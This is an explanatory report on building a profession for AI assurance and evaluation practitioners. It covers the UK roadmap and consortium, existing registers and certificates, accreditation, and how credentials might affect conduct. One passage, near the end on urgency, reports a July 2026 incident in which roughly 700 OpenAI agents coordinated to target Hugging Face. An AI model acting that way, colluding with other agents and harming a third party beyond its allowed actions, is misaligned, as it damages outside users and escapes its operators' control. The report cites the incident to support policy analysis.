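# Professional Membership and Qualifications for AI Safety and Evaluation Practitioners

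## What a professional body does, and who tests AI systems

A professional body is an association of people in the same occupation. It sets conditions for joining, usually offers teaching, writes a code of conduct and in most cases can expel members who break the code. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers have long had such bodies. The people who test artificial intelligence systems have only the beginnings of one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised to support a profession for them, and private organisations already offer training and certificates.

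Supporters expect a profession to improve the quality of the work and give the people who rely on it more confidence. It is harder to establish whether membership changes how people behave, especially when it is voluntary. No study has yet measured how an AI credential affects its holder's conduct, so the evidence has to come from occupations that have used credentials, codes and oaths for longer.

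### The people and who pays them

A safety engineer designs, trains or monitors an AI system so that it does not cause harm, and usually works for the company that builds it. An evaluator tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as skill at hacking. Some evaluators also work for the developer, while others are external. Their work is part of a broader field, AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Assurance also includes AI audits, which are structured checks of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria.

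Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for *Going pro?* and sort AI assessment by the assessor's distance from the developer. In first-party work, a company assesses its own products. A second-party assessor has a contract with the company, and a third-party assessor has none. The researchers concede that these two categories can be hard to separate in practice. A company's own staff know the system best and can often trace a risk to the design choice that caused it, but they are paid by the company that wants to release the product.

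Outside evaluators have the same problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly choose and pay them. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The paper compares these evaluators to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the banks whose securities they rated.

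Evaluators can be funded in different ways even when they work at the same company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays directly for in-house evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic says that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, also has people at Anthropic, but it is funded mainly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. The research group Epoch AI is funded mostly by grants and donations, plus contracts with large AI companies and government agencies,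 according to its *support us* page.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still have other ties to the developer. The Straits Times also reports that critics have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced systems own shares in the companies that build them, and recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company being audited. A professional code could include a similar rule.

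The remaining group works at government institutes, which taxpayers fund. Britain's AI Security Institute studies the security risks of advanced AI, and similar bodies in other countries test models jointly with it. Staff at these institutes do different jobs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan staff built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Anyone designing a qualification for "evaluators" would have to decide whether it covers both running models and preparing tests.

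A professional body would also have to decide how far to extend membership beyond people who test frontier models. The UK government estimates that the British AI assurance sector employs 12,500 people, while Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified independent evaluators as small and closely tied to developers' staff.

### One evaluator and her credentials

Certification confirms that a person has met set criteria. For example, someone who tests language models might take a course, pass an examination and receive a certificate, but that certificate would not cover the models they test. The word "certification" also applies to products, which causes confusion. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market.

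Next she applies for registration, which puts her name on a list kept by a professional body or the state. As the UK government uses the term, a registering body compares a person's existing skills and experience with a professional standard. Other registers require little more than a name and address, so a client can't tell from the word "registered" alone whether someone is competent.

Some years later Joan earns chartered status. In Britain this is a senior professional title that a body awards under its royal charter, typically after other members have judged the candidate's experience. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is one such body and has called for the registration of AI assurance professionals. In other countries, "chartered" may have no legal meaning.

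At present, anyone can test AI systems for a living and call themselves an AI evaluator. If Parliament made "AI evaluator" a protected title, only qualified people could lawfully use it, but unqualified people could still do the work. British law protects the title "architect" in this way, though anyone may design a building. Only a licensing requirement would stop unqualified people from testing models, because it would make the work itself unlawful without legal permission. British dentists need such a licence.

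Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to certify, test or inspect. In Britain it comes from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The body that examined Joan could be accredited, and so could her employer, but Joan herself could not. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which an accreditor approves the certifying body, the certifying body examines people like Joan, and her firm keeps its official designation as a verifier only while its staff hold current certificates. Most of this system does not exist. According to the UK government, no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates in AI assurance.

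### Five ways membership could change conduct

Joan now has several credentials. They might lead to better conduct in five ways, each of which depends on conditions that a new body may not be able to meet.

A professional body can restrict who it admits. This doesn't improve any individual, but it improves the work clients receive if the entry test identifies people who behave well and clients then avoid everyone else. An exam on definitions is unlikely to identify those people. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic science, where some laboratories slip test cases into routine work so that the analyst doesn't know which cases are real. This comes closer to measuring how a person behaves in everyday work.

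A professional body can teach its members, which helps where bad work comes from ignorance. But teaching needs settled knowledge, and AI evaluation has rather little. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for testing agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. A syllabus can go out of date quickly when methods change that much. Teaching also does little about an evaluator who knows that a result is misleading and signs it off anyway.

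Membership might also lead Joan to see herself as an evaluator who happens to work for this firm, with colleagues elsewhere whose good opinion she wants to keep. For this professional identity to matter, she needs regular contact with those colleagues, norms that they actually share, and some reminder of those norms when she makes a decision. Groves and colleagues found that many practitioners already have strong moral motives, but warn that such norms are hard to scale and may erode when clients want quick or pleasing answers. A shared identity can also narrow what evaluators look for. Kalkar and colleagues fear a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers hold the same views about which risks count.

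The threat of expulsion will deter a member who weighs only gains and losses if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *G* is the gain from misconduct, *p* the chance that it ends in expulsion and *L* the loss that expulsion brings. Suppose that hiding a bad result wins Joan's firm a contract worth £20,000 to her, and that one such case in twenty leads to expulsion. Expulsion must then cost her more than £400,000 to deter her. Losing a licence could cost her that much over her career, but losing a voluntary certificate probably could not, since she may carry on working without it.

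Misconduct is also hard to discover, because so much of the evidence is confidential. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and evaluators in the lowest tier need approval before they publish. A disciplinary committee needs complaints and documents, and it must be willing to act against a well-known member. Two interviewees in *Going pro?* wanted regulators to handle enforcement.

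Finally, the body can support a member who refuses an instruction. Suppose Joan's manager tells her to drop an unfavourable test from a report. With a clear rule, she can answer that her profession forbids it, and a useful body would also offer legal advice, money if she loses her job and perhaps a public statement. This only works if the body does not depend on employers for its income, Joan's confidentiality agreement lets her describe the dispute to it, and her manager cannot give the report to somebody who is not bound by the rule. Contracts can provide some of this protection without a professional body. CNA reports that Anthropic may demand narrow redactions from METR but cannot veto its findings, and that METR may question the redactions in public. But those rights belong to METR and do not protect a safety engineer employed by a developer.

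### Degrees of compulsion

Expulsion and refusal both gain force as it becomes harder to work without the credential. Five degrees are worth separating:

1. Free choice: Joan takes a certificate because the course interests her, and no client ever asks about it.
2. Customer demand: clients tend to pick firms with certified staff, so her employer encourages her to sit the examination.
3. Contract condition: a bank's tender states that only certified evaluators may work on the job.
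4. Legal advantage: nobody has to hold the credential, but a court gives more weight to a report signed by someone who does.
5. Legal requirement: Joan may not work, or may not do certain work, without it, as with California's new duty on AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

A scheme can be more or less compulsory than its wording suggests. A certificate that its issuer calls voluntary is close to compulsory if every large buyer requires it in contracts. But a legal duty to register may require little more than filling in a form if registration involves no check of competence.

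### The selection effect

Whether membership is compulsory also affects how well its effects can be measured. If everyone must join, there are no non-members to compare them with. Voluntary membership allows a comparison, but members and non-members probably differed before anyone joined (a selection effect).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 practitioners, half are careful, and 2% of them commit misconduct in a given year. The other half are careless, and 8% of them do. A professional body opens, and 80% of the careful practitioners join, but only 20% of the careless ones. Joining has no effect on anyone's conduct.

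| | Careful | Careless | Cases of misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | 100 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 3.2% |
| Non-members | 100 | 400 | 2 + 32 = 34 | 6.8% |

Members now commit misconduct less than half as often as non-members, but this is not evidence that membership improves conduct, because there are still 50 cases in total, the same number as before the body opened. The difference is still useful to a client who cannot tell careful people from careless ones, since hiring a member cuts the risk of misconduct from 5% to 3.2%.

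Selection can also work in the opposite direction, with careless practitioners more likely to join than careful ones. Groves and colleagues worry that a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner, and one interviewee told them that many people "in the trenches" already have the expertise and need no further certificate. If the joining rates were swapped, so that 20% of careful practitioners and 80% of careless ones joined, the misconduct rate would be 6.8% among members and 3.2% among non-members. If membership then halved each member's misconduct, the members' rate would fall to 3.4%, still slightly higher than the non-members' rate. A simple comparison would make the scheme look ineffective even though it had prevented 17 cases.

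Adjusting the comparison for age, experience and employer accounts only for recorded differences, and carefulness is rarely recorded. The cleanest remedy is for researchers to offer the course or the oath to people at random, then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. They must include those who declined the offer along with those who accepted, or the comparison will again be biased by who chose to take part.

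Where a lottery is impossible, researchers can use a change in the law instead. If one state makes a credential compulsory and its neighbour does not, they can compare how conduct changed in each, assuming the changes would otherwise have been the same. They can also compare candidates who just passed an examination with those who just failed, since the two groups are probably much alike. This comparison measures the effect of holding the credential but not of studying for it, since both groups studied. Tracking the same people before and after they join gives weaker evidence, because some will have joined because they had already decided to improve their conduct.

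All these designs also need a measure of misconduct that works equally well for members and non-members. Complaints often don't, because clients can report a member to the professional body but may have nowhere to report a non-member.

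## The United Kingdom's plan for an AI assurance profession

The British government took up AI assurance largely for economic reasons. It valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. But customers had no reliable way to tell good assurance from bad. The government's September 2025 roadmap cited a World Privacy Forum report finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assurance firms, particularly small ones, said they struggled to find and keep people with the right skills.

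### Three routes to better assurance

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wrote the roadmap, considered three ways to raise quality: supporting certification or registration for individual practitioners, backing a quality mark for the processes they use, such as bias audits or risk assessments, or relying on accreditation of the firms that employ them.

A quality mark for processes would make it clearer to customers what they were buying. It would also help British firms sell abroad, because it would be based on international technical standards. DSIT's concerns were mostly practical. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have not taken part because of the cost. Assurers combine their methods differently for each client, which makes it hard to define a standard process.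 A quality mark could also give the false impression that experts agree on best practice, and discourage firms from changing their methods as the field improves.

Accrediting firms presents similar problems. DSIT thought general requirements would be hard to write because assurance services vary so much. It saw more immediate promise in checking a firm's management system, the procedures that keep its work consistent. UKAS was already running a pilot for organisations that certify AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but few other suitable standards existed.

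DSIT saw the greatest near-term potential in professional schemes for individuals. These could let firms show customers that their staff were competent and give newcomers a recognised way into the work. Its example was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity workers. DSIT suggested starting with AI auditors, because auditing is relatively mature and very important to independent verification.

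DSIT's main objection to certifying processes, that the methods are unsettled, also weakens its case for certifying individuals first. Examiners need settled methods too, and the roadmap concedes that nobody yet knows what combination of skills an assurer needs. A better argument for starting with individuals, which DSIT did not make, is that some parts of a profession can come before the methods settle. For example, a rule against hiding unfavourable results works equally well whichever test is used.

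DSIT also considered going straight to a regulated industry body with a professional standard, but concluded that this "may be premature". A regulator set up in 2025 would have had no agreed standard to enforce. DSIT had worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on what AI auditors need to know. They found that all auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex systems. Firms were training auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use. "There's no university course for this," one practitioner says in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW.

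### The consortium and its first year

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, to write the missing documents. BCS leads the consortium and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. The consortium has an initial term of one year.

Besides BCS, the core members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (Britain's national measurement institute), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an international group on AI quality, and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, serve as independent experts. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group. There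 are also observers, whom BCS does not name.

Several of these organisations would gain business from a successful profession. BSI already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, UKAS would accredit the certifiers, and BCS runs professional registers. This is hard to avoid because most people who understand certification work for certifiers. The gap in technical expertise is a bigger problem, because the core group includes no frontier AI developer, no independent evaluator such as METR, and no representative of the AI Security Institute. The group is probably better suited to auditing AI that a bank or hospital has bought than to testing the most advanced models.

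The consortium has five workstreams, which BCS sets out with what each must deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | Task | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | Define what assurers must know, and routes in from fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit | A skills and competencies framework |
| Code of ethics and registration | Set standards for behaviour, independence and accountability, and find a way for people to show that they follow them | A voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registration and recognition |
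| Information access | Map what assurers need to see for each type of work, and what stops them seeing it | Requirements on information access |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Compare British practice with international frameworks, including those of the EU and US | Recommendations on data standards and on compatibility across borders |
| Building the profession | Consider growth, certification versus registration, and internal versus third-party assurance | A vision paper with recommendations |

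The consortium's timetable is faster than the roadmap's. DSIT had planned to introduce certification or registration only after the code, the skills framework and the information map existed. The consortium is to produce a registration process in the same year as the code, and BCS calls a professional register the "likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code. The fifth workstream is still weighing certification against registration. The result could easily be a register that lists everyone who has signed the code, since that is the quickest kind to build, with the test of competence left for later.

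The published tasks also include no procedure for complaints or expulsion. The drafters may well add one, since a code that covers "accountability" seems to need it. Without one, the code could not deter anyone determined to break it.

None of the documents seems to have been made public by the start of December 2026. techUK's *One year on*, the notice for a meeting on 28 September, describes the code, the framework and the information map as still under way, and says the organisers planned to test the "emerging" skills framework against practitioners' experience. It also lists the lack of a professional body among the sector's problems. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the turn of December, says the consortium is "driving work on the profession" but doesn't mention a finished code or framework. The first year runs until June 2027, so the consortium hasn't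 missed a deadline.

In July 2026, however, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that created the consortium, and spread its functions across government (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium, remains responsible for AI and will attend cabinet. The plan therefore still has a political sponsor, who is arguably more senior than before.

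Industry's main contribution comes through techUK, which had been working on the question before the roadmap appeared. Its April 2025 paper *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* found that the people responsible for using AI properly inside companies had unclearly defined roles, no career path, and no standard skills or training. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, such people are "largely piecing it together themselves". techUK then planned four workshops for May 2026, one for each of the roadmap's main actions, and invited assurance providers, technology companies, officials and users of AI. Its membership gives the consortium access to people who know how assurance works in practice, and also gives a voice to the companies that assurers will have to criticise.

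### What practitioners agree on

*Going pro?*, an interview study by Groves and colleagues, is the fullest source on the views of people who already do assurance work. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, ran the study and finished the interviews in February 2025, before the roadmap came out. The 15 interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, training providers and people from standards bodies.

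They broadly agreed that the purpose of assurance is to check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them. They also agreed that it requires technical skill, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. Nearly all thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, and most wanted a government or national accreditation scheme to back it.

They also thought it unlikely that any one person would have deep expertise in all three areas. In their view, good assurance comes from a team of specialists who can explain their work to one another. This is a problem for a plan that starts with individuals, because a client who hires a certified auditor still doesn't know whether the auditor's firm has a lawyer who understands the relevant rules or a statistician who can check the figures. Accrediting firms, which DSIT put off, could address this. As a partial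 remedy, Groves and colleagues suggest separate certification tracks for subjects such as technical testing, risk management and law, so that a client could at least see which specialisms a team had.

### Where they disagree

Interviewees agreed less about the details. Those with a background in finance objected to using "audit" loosely because it has a specific regulatory meaning. Others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients. If auditors are to be the first people certified, a certifying body would have to decide which activities count as audits.

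Interviewees disagreed on who should do the certifying. Many suggested their own organisations, and several also suggested them for setting technical standards. Some had a financial stake in the answer, since the sample included training providers such as ForHumanity and Babl AI. This conflict of interest suggests that a body without a product to sell should decide who certifies, and the consortium only partly fits that description.

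Interviewees also differed over whether a weak standard is better than none. Some thought even an imperfect one would get companies moving in the right direction. Others feared it would reduce assurance to box-ticking and discredit the profession. One auditor complained that a company could satisfy parts of ISO 42001 with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that he could "build a Walmart between the two". A code of ethics could easily have the same fault if it only requires evaluators to "act with integrity", since nearly everyone can claim to comply. Readers can check compliance with a more specific rule, such as a requirement to report every test, including the ones that went badly.

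Doubts about whether experienced people would bother with a certificate matter more if the scheme is voluntary. A new certificate would gain credibility if well-known evaluators held it, and would be harder to establish without them. One interviewee proposed separate layers for experienced people and newcomers, which might help if the senior layer recognised past work instead of requiring another course. The same interviewee said that some existing certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which.

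Groves and colleagues conclude that any scheme will need an enforcement mechanism for malpractice, whoever runs it. Two interviewees looked to regulators, and a third thought UKAS should set the rules for certified providers. But UKAS deals only with organisations, so someone else would still have to discipline individuals.

A sample of 15 is enough to bring out the main objections to a scheme, and the consortium would be unwise to ignore any of them. But the sample can't show how common each view is. Even if it had been random, an opinion voiced by two of the 15 could be held by anywhere from about 2% to 40% of the field. It wasn't random, and because the interviews were semi-structured, the other 13 may never have raised the subject. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that interviewees had different incentives. The interviews also record what practitioners expect,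 so they can't measure whether certified people behave better.

The study and the plan also involve some of the same people and organisations. Adam Leon Smith was an interviewee and is now one of the consortium's independent experts, while the Ada Lovelace Institute is a core member. This should help the findings reach the people drafting the code, but it also means that the study and the consortium's support for professionalisation are not independent endorsements.

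### What the public wants

BCS has also asked the public. It commissioned a YouGov survey of over 2,000 British adults, and BCS reports four main results:

- 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a public register and follow an independent code, "like doctors or lawyers".
- 82% believed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be professionally registered and held to independent standards.
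- 75% said that they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code.
- 50% said that an independent body, such as BCS, should be responsible for upholding standards.

With a sample of that size, chance could move the 85% by only a couple of points. The wording could matter more, because the comparison with doctors and lawyers makes registration sound normal, and the statement as BCS reports it mentions no drawbacks, such as higher prices or fewer people able to do the work. But even if a more neutral question lowered the figure by 20 points, it would still be a clear majority.

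But the majority wants an obligation, and the government is offering a voluntary scheme. An IT professional who dislikes the code can decline to register and keep working, which the 85% said should not happen. The consortium is also designing its code for the people who check systems that affect the public, while respondents were asked about the people who work on those systems, including the developers and engineers who build them. The poll is therefore decent evidence of support for a much larger scheme than the one planned.

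The finding that people say they would trust a registered professional more also needs careful interpretation, because they would presumably feel this way whether or not registration had changed anyone's behaviour.

BCS has an interest in registration because it offers membership, professional registration and chartered status. It believes AI practitioners should be required to register, ideally as chartered professionals, and when the roadmap came out, it said the roadmap reflected long-standing recommendations from its members. BCS also paid for the survey that supports registration and now leads the group designing it. Its interest does not make the poll figures wrong.

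A survey of BCS's own members points the same way, but it is weaker evidence. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that four out of five wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. They had already chosen to join a professional body, so they are likely to be keener on credentials than colleagues who haven't.

### The case for starting without compulsion

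Supporters of the plan have a good reply to the complaint that a voluntary scheme is too weak. In 2026 there was no agreed standard that a law could have required AI assurers to meet. An examination needs a syllabus based on an agreed list of skills, and a disciplinary panel needs a code to apply. A voluntary scheme can produce all of these, and its mistakes do less harm, because a bad rule would lose the body some members, whereas the same rule in a statute would bind everyone until Parliament had time to change it.

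New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of what can go wrong. It requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a measure, the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought this was a poor proxy for the risks. A tool can treat every group alike and still be bad at choosing candidates. Some interviewees still valued the law for getting companies used to audits.

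Voluntary registration could also become harder to avoid without any new law. According to techUK, investors are asking for evidence of assurance before they invest, insurers are considering it when they decide on cover, and purchasing teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. Once a register exists, any of them could require registration, and the government could be the first to do so. BCS wants registration to be an essential condition for all public sector technology roles, including those of contractors, and ministers could probably achieve much of that through hiring and procurement. This would make registration a contract condition for a large group of workers and give the consortium's code much more force than a purely voluntary code would have.

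*Going pro?* includes a historical parallel that supporters could use. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, waived its patent rights and ran crash tests to show that the belt protected people. Other manufacturers adopted it, and British law then required carmakers to fit belts in 1965 and drivers to wear them in 1983. The voluntary stage produced the knowledge that the later laws relied on, but drivers could legally leave their belts off for the 18 years between the two requirements. Volvo also had evidence that its belt worked, while nobody has yet run a comparable test of an AI assurance certificate.

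Some supporters think that events have made the matter more urgent. Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, told a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026 that professions acquire codes and oversight because society learns, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. O'Sullivan reports that she referred to the Hugging Face incident that July, in which roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to target the platform, which developers use to share AI models. The incident is a strong argument for doing something about the conduct of people who build and test frontier AI, but a weaker one for this plan, because the government proposes to start with third-party auditors. The agents were running on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the people best placed to stop them were its safety engineers. The consortium is also considering internal assurance, and a code that covered a developer's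 own staff would be more relevant to an incident of this kind.

The larger weakness in the supporters' case is that it depends on somebody later using what the voluntary scheme produces. The roadmap sets no date for deciding whether membership should stay optional and specifies no event that would prompt the decision, such as a serious failure by an unregistered auditor or few experienced evaluators joining. The consortium's fifth workstream could recommend a date or an event. If it doesn't, companies that are comfortable with a voluntary code will be able to cite the code as a reason not to legislate.

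## Registers and certificates already on offer to AI practitioners

AI practitioners can already get credentials without waiting for the British consortium. The Institute of Science and Technology (IST), a British professional body for technical staff, opened an AI register in autumn 2023. The International Association of Privacy Professionals launched an AI governance examination in March 2024 (IAPP, 2024). PECB, an international certification company, examines people who audit or set up AI management systems. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI audit, and ForHumanity and Babl AI run schemes for algorithm auditors. All of these credentials are voluntary.

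To assess candidates, IST asks them to document their past work, while PECB relies mainly on an examination and a minimum amount of experience.

### Joan applies to the register

IST started work on its register in 2020, and a steering group that included specialists from government, industry and academia approved the standards, according to IST's *Professional Accreditation Framework for AI Practitioners*. The register's three levels are Registered Technician (RTechAI), Registered Practitioner (RPAI) and Advanced Practitioner (APAI).

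Suppose that Joan has a degree and has tested language models for three years. She would probably apply for RPAI, which IST considers suitable for people with two to three years of relevant experience and a qualification just below a bachelor's degree. Her application would go like this:

1. She joins IST as a Member and agrees to follow its code of conduct.
2. She writes a competency report, which explains how her work meets IST's criteria, and a second report on her professional development over the previous year.
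3. She sends both with an extended CV, her qualification certificates, the details of two referees and a £100 fee.
4. Two assessors, each registered at her level or higher, review the application. She normally hears within four to six weeks.
5. The assessors can accept her, give her three months to supply more evidence, or reject her. If they reject her, she gets guidance and can appeal, and IST refunds all but £20 of the fee.
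6. Every year she renews her membership, pays another £100, submits a new development record and shows that she is still practising.

Membership costs extra. IST (2022) charged Members £54 a year, so at that rate Joan would pay £154 a year in total.

IST's *Guidance and Standards for AI Practitioner Competence and Commitment* (2023) sets out the criteria in five areas: knowledge, ethical responsibility, communication, critical evaluation and professionalism. Some cover conduct that matters in an evaluator. For example, Joan has to show that she raises problems with senior staff and that she "recognises and acts when work needs to be repeated or stopped". A good assessor could learn a lot from an account of the time she stopped a test.

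But Joan chooses which episodes to describe and who her referees are, although at least one referee must have dealt with her professionally. None of the published steps requires an assessor to watch her work or set her a problem. The process could therefore favour a careless evaluator with one good story over a careful one who writes badly.

The register also covers a much wider group than evaluators. IST welcomes project managers who regularly work with models, and people from any discipline, "from historians to geographers". An RPAI candidate must supervise the testing of models, but can partly meet this criterion by bringing in a specialist. A client therefore can't assume that someone with the letters RPAI after their name knows how to test a model. IST is reviewing the criteria, so they may soon change, and it asks candidates to get in touch for information in the meantime.

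At the entry level, the University of Sheffield offers a four-week course, with 20 hours of live online teaching, designed to teach the knowledge needed to apply for RTechAI. IST also looks for at least a year of relevant experience, so a newcomer with only the course would not normally qualify.

IST does not give the number of registrants on its main register page, so it is hard to judge how far the scheme has spread or who joins. The 2023 handbook includes three comments from registrants, but it came out just as the AI register opened, so they were probably on IST's older registers. The comments mention professional recognition, job interviews and career planning. These are good reasons to register, but none of the comments describes doing the work differently afterwards.

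### An examination for auditors

PECB's two certificates, Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor, are based on the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A Lead Implementer sets up the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI, and a Lead Auditor checks them against the standard. Neither job necessarily involves testing a model.

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* divides the auditor's syllabus into seven subjects. Two cover AI and the contents of the standard, and five cover auditing, from general principles to managing an audit programme. Candidates must know the principles of integrity and independence and recognise situations that would discredit an auditor. A multiple-choice exam can test that knowledge, but not whether an auditor will stay independent when a client threatens to leave.

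The experience requirement is stricter than IST's. A Lead Auditor needs five years of professional experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work. PECB checks these against the application and CV, and asks for referees' contact details. Joan has only three years' experience, so she would not qualify, however good she was at testing models. She may also never have audited a management system.

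The table compares the five credentials that IST and PECB award.

| | IST: RTechAI, RPAI and APAI | PECB: Lead Auditor and Lead Implementer |
|---|---|---|
| What candidates must show | Knowledge, ethical responsibility, communication, critical evaluation and professionalism | Ability to audit or set up an AI management system |
| Experience | About one year, two to three years or five years, depending on level | Five years, including two in AI management, plus 300 hours of audits or projects |
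| Method | Written evidence and two referees, reviewed by two assessors | Three-hour multiple-choice examination with a 70% pass mark, plus a check of experience and two referees |
| Cost | £50, £100 or £150 a year, plus membership | Application fee, then a maintenance fee |
| Renewal | Every year, with a development record | Every three years, with 90 hours of professional development |
| Code | IST's general code of conduct | PECB's code of ethics |
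| Complaints | Censure, suspension or expulsion | Suspension during an investigation; possible revocation |

PECB counts training, private study and seminars, as well as audits, toward the 90 hours required for renewal. An auditor could apparently renew by continuing to study, without anyone checking the quality of their audits.

### Accreditation since the roadmap

In its roadmap, the UK government found that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. The second finding is now out of date. UKAS extended PECB's accreditation to both AI certificates on 18 August 2026, according to PECB (2026), and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 3 November, lists them.

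Taken literally, the roadmap was probably wrong when it came out. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2023) lists PECB as accredited for certificates in information security and quality management, and PECB released the first version of its AI scheme in December 2024. So an organisation with UKAS accreditation already had a certification scheme for AI auditors, although UKAS had not accredited that scheme. The government presumably meant that no certificate in AI assurance was itself accredited.

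Accreditation applies to named certificates, so an organisation may offer both accredited and unaccredited ones. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four credentials that the American accreditor ANAB recognises. All four concern privacy, and the AI governance certificate is not among them. An employer could easily assume that the accreditation covered all of IAPP's certificates. TRECCERT, another certification company, reports that ANAB has accredited its Lead Auditor and Lead Implementer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. TRECCERT and PECB both advertise a world first, and the claims are compatible because one refers to ANAB and the other to UKAS.

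UKAS has also accredited BSI to certify that an organisation's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). PECB, by contrast, certifies the people who set up or audit such systems.

Leanie Du Toit, a director at UKAS, described PECB's accreditation as independent assurance that PECB runs its certification schemes "competently, consistently and impartially". This assurance is valuable because PECB collects fees from the people it certifies and also provides courses through a network of 2,100 trainers, so it has a commercial reason to let candidates pass. A check on impartiality should make it harder to get a certificate simply by paying for it. But the check covers how PECB runs its schemes, so it is little evidence of how certified auditors behave with their clients.

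It also addresses only part of the roadmap's concern about quality. A company that wants its AI policies audited can now look for someone with a UKAS-accredited certificate, but PECB's certificates are much less help to a company that wants someone to test the AI system itself.

UKAS's November schedule still refers to the 2012 edition of the international standard for bodies that certify people. The new edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), came out in March, and PECB will presumably also have to update its accreditation to match.

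### What "chartered" guarantees

In February 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Board of America (ARTiBA), a private organisation, launched two titles, Chartered AI Engineering Professional and Chartered AI Business Professional. It describes them as its highest level of recognition (ARTiBA, 2026) and assesses candidates on their experience, "professional maturity" and readiness for senior responsibility.

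ARTiBA promises a "rigorous evaluation process" in its announcement but doesn't explain how it works. The announcement mentions no examination, fee, code of conduct, complaints procedure or outside accreditor. ARTiBA may have some of these, but a client can't infer them from the word "chartered". "Charter" is ARTiBA's own name for the credential, and the announcement mentions no royal charter or other legal authority. The title shows that ARTiBA has accepted the holder under its own criteria.

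ARTiBA also reports that more than 500 people pre-registered. This shows interest in the titles, but it isn't a count of holders because those people had not yet completed the assessment.

British chartered titles have outside backing that IST's AI titles lack. IST awards the title of Chartered Scientist, for example, under a licence from the Science Council, which keeps the register. The Science Council therefore has some control over who receives the title. IST created the AI register itself and runs it alongside the Science Council's registers. None of IST's three AI titles includes the word "chartered".

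Even a royal charter mainly gives a client information about the body that holds it. The client still has to read the body's entry requirements to find out what a chartered member has done to earn the title, and its disciplinary rules to find out what happens after misconduct.

### Complaints and expulsion

IST already has a disciplinary process, which the consortium's published tasks do not include. Under IST's *Disciplinary Procedure* (2018), an employer, a colleague, another member or anyone from the public can complain in writing. If an investigator finds a case to answer, a committee of three, with no more than one from IST's Executive, decides by majority and gives written reasons. The committee can censure a member, suspend them for up to three years or expel them, even if they resign after the investigation starts. Members can appeal against suspension or expulsion.

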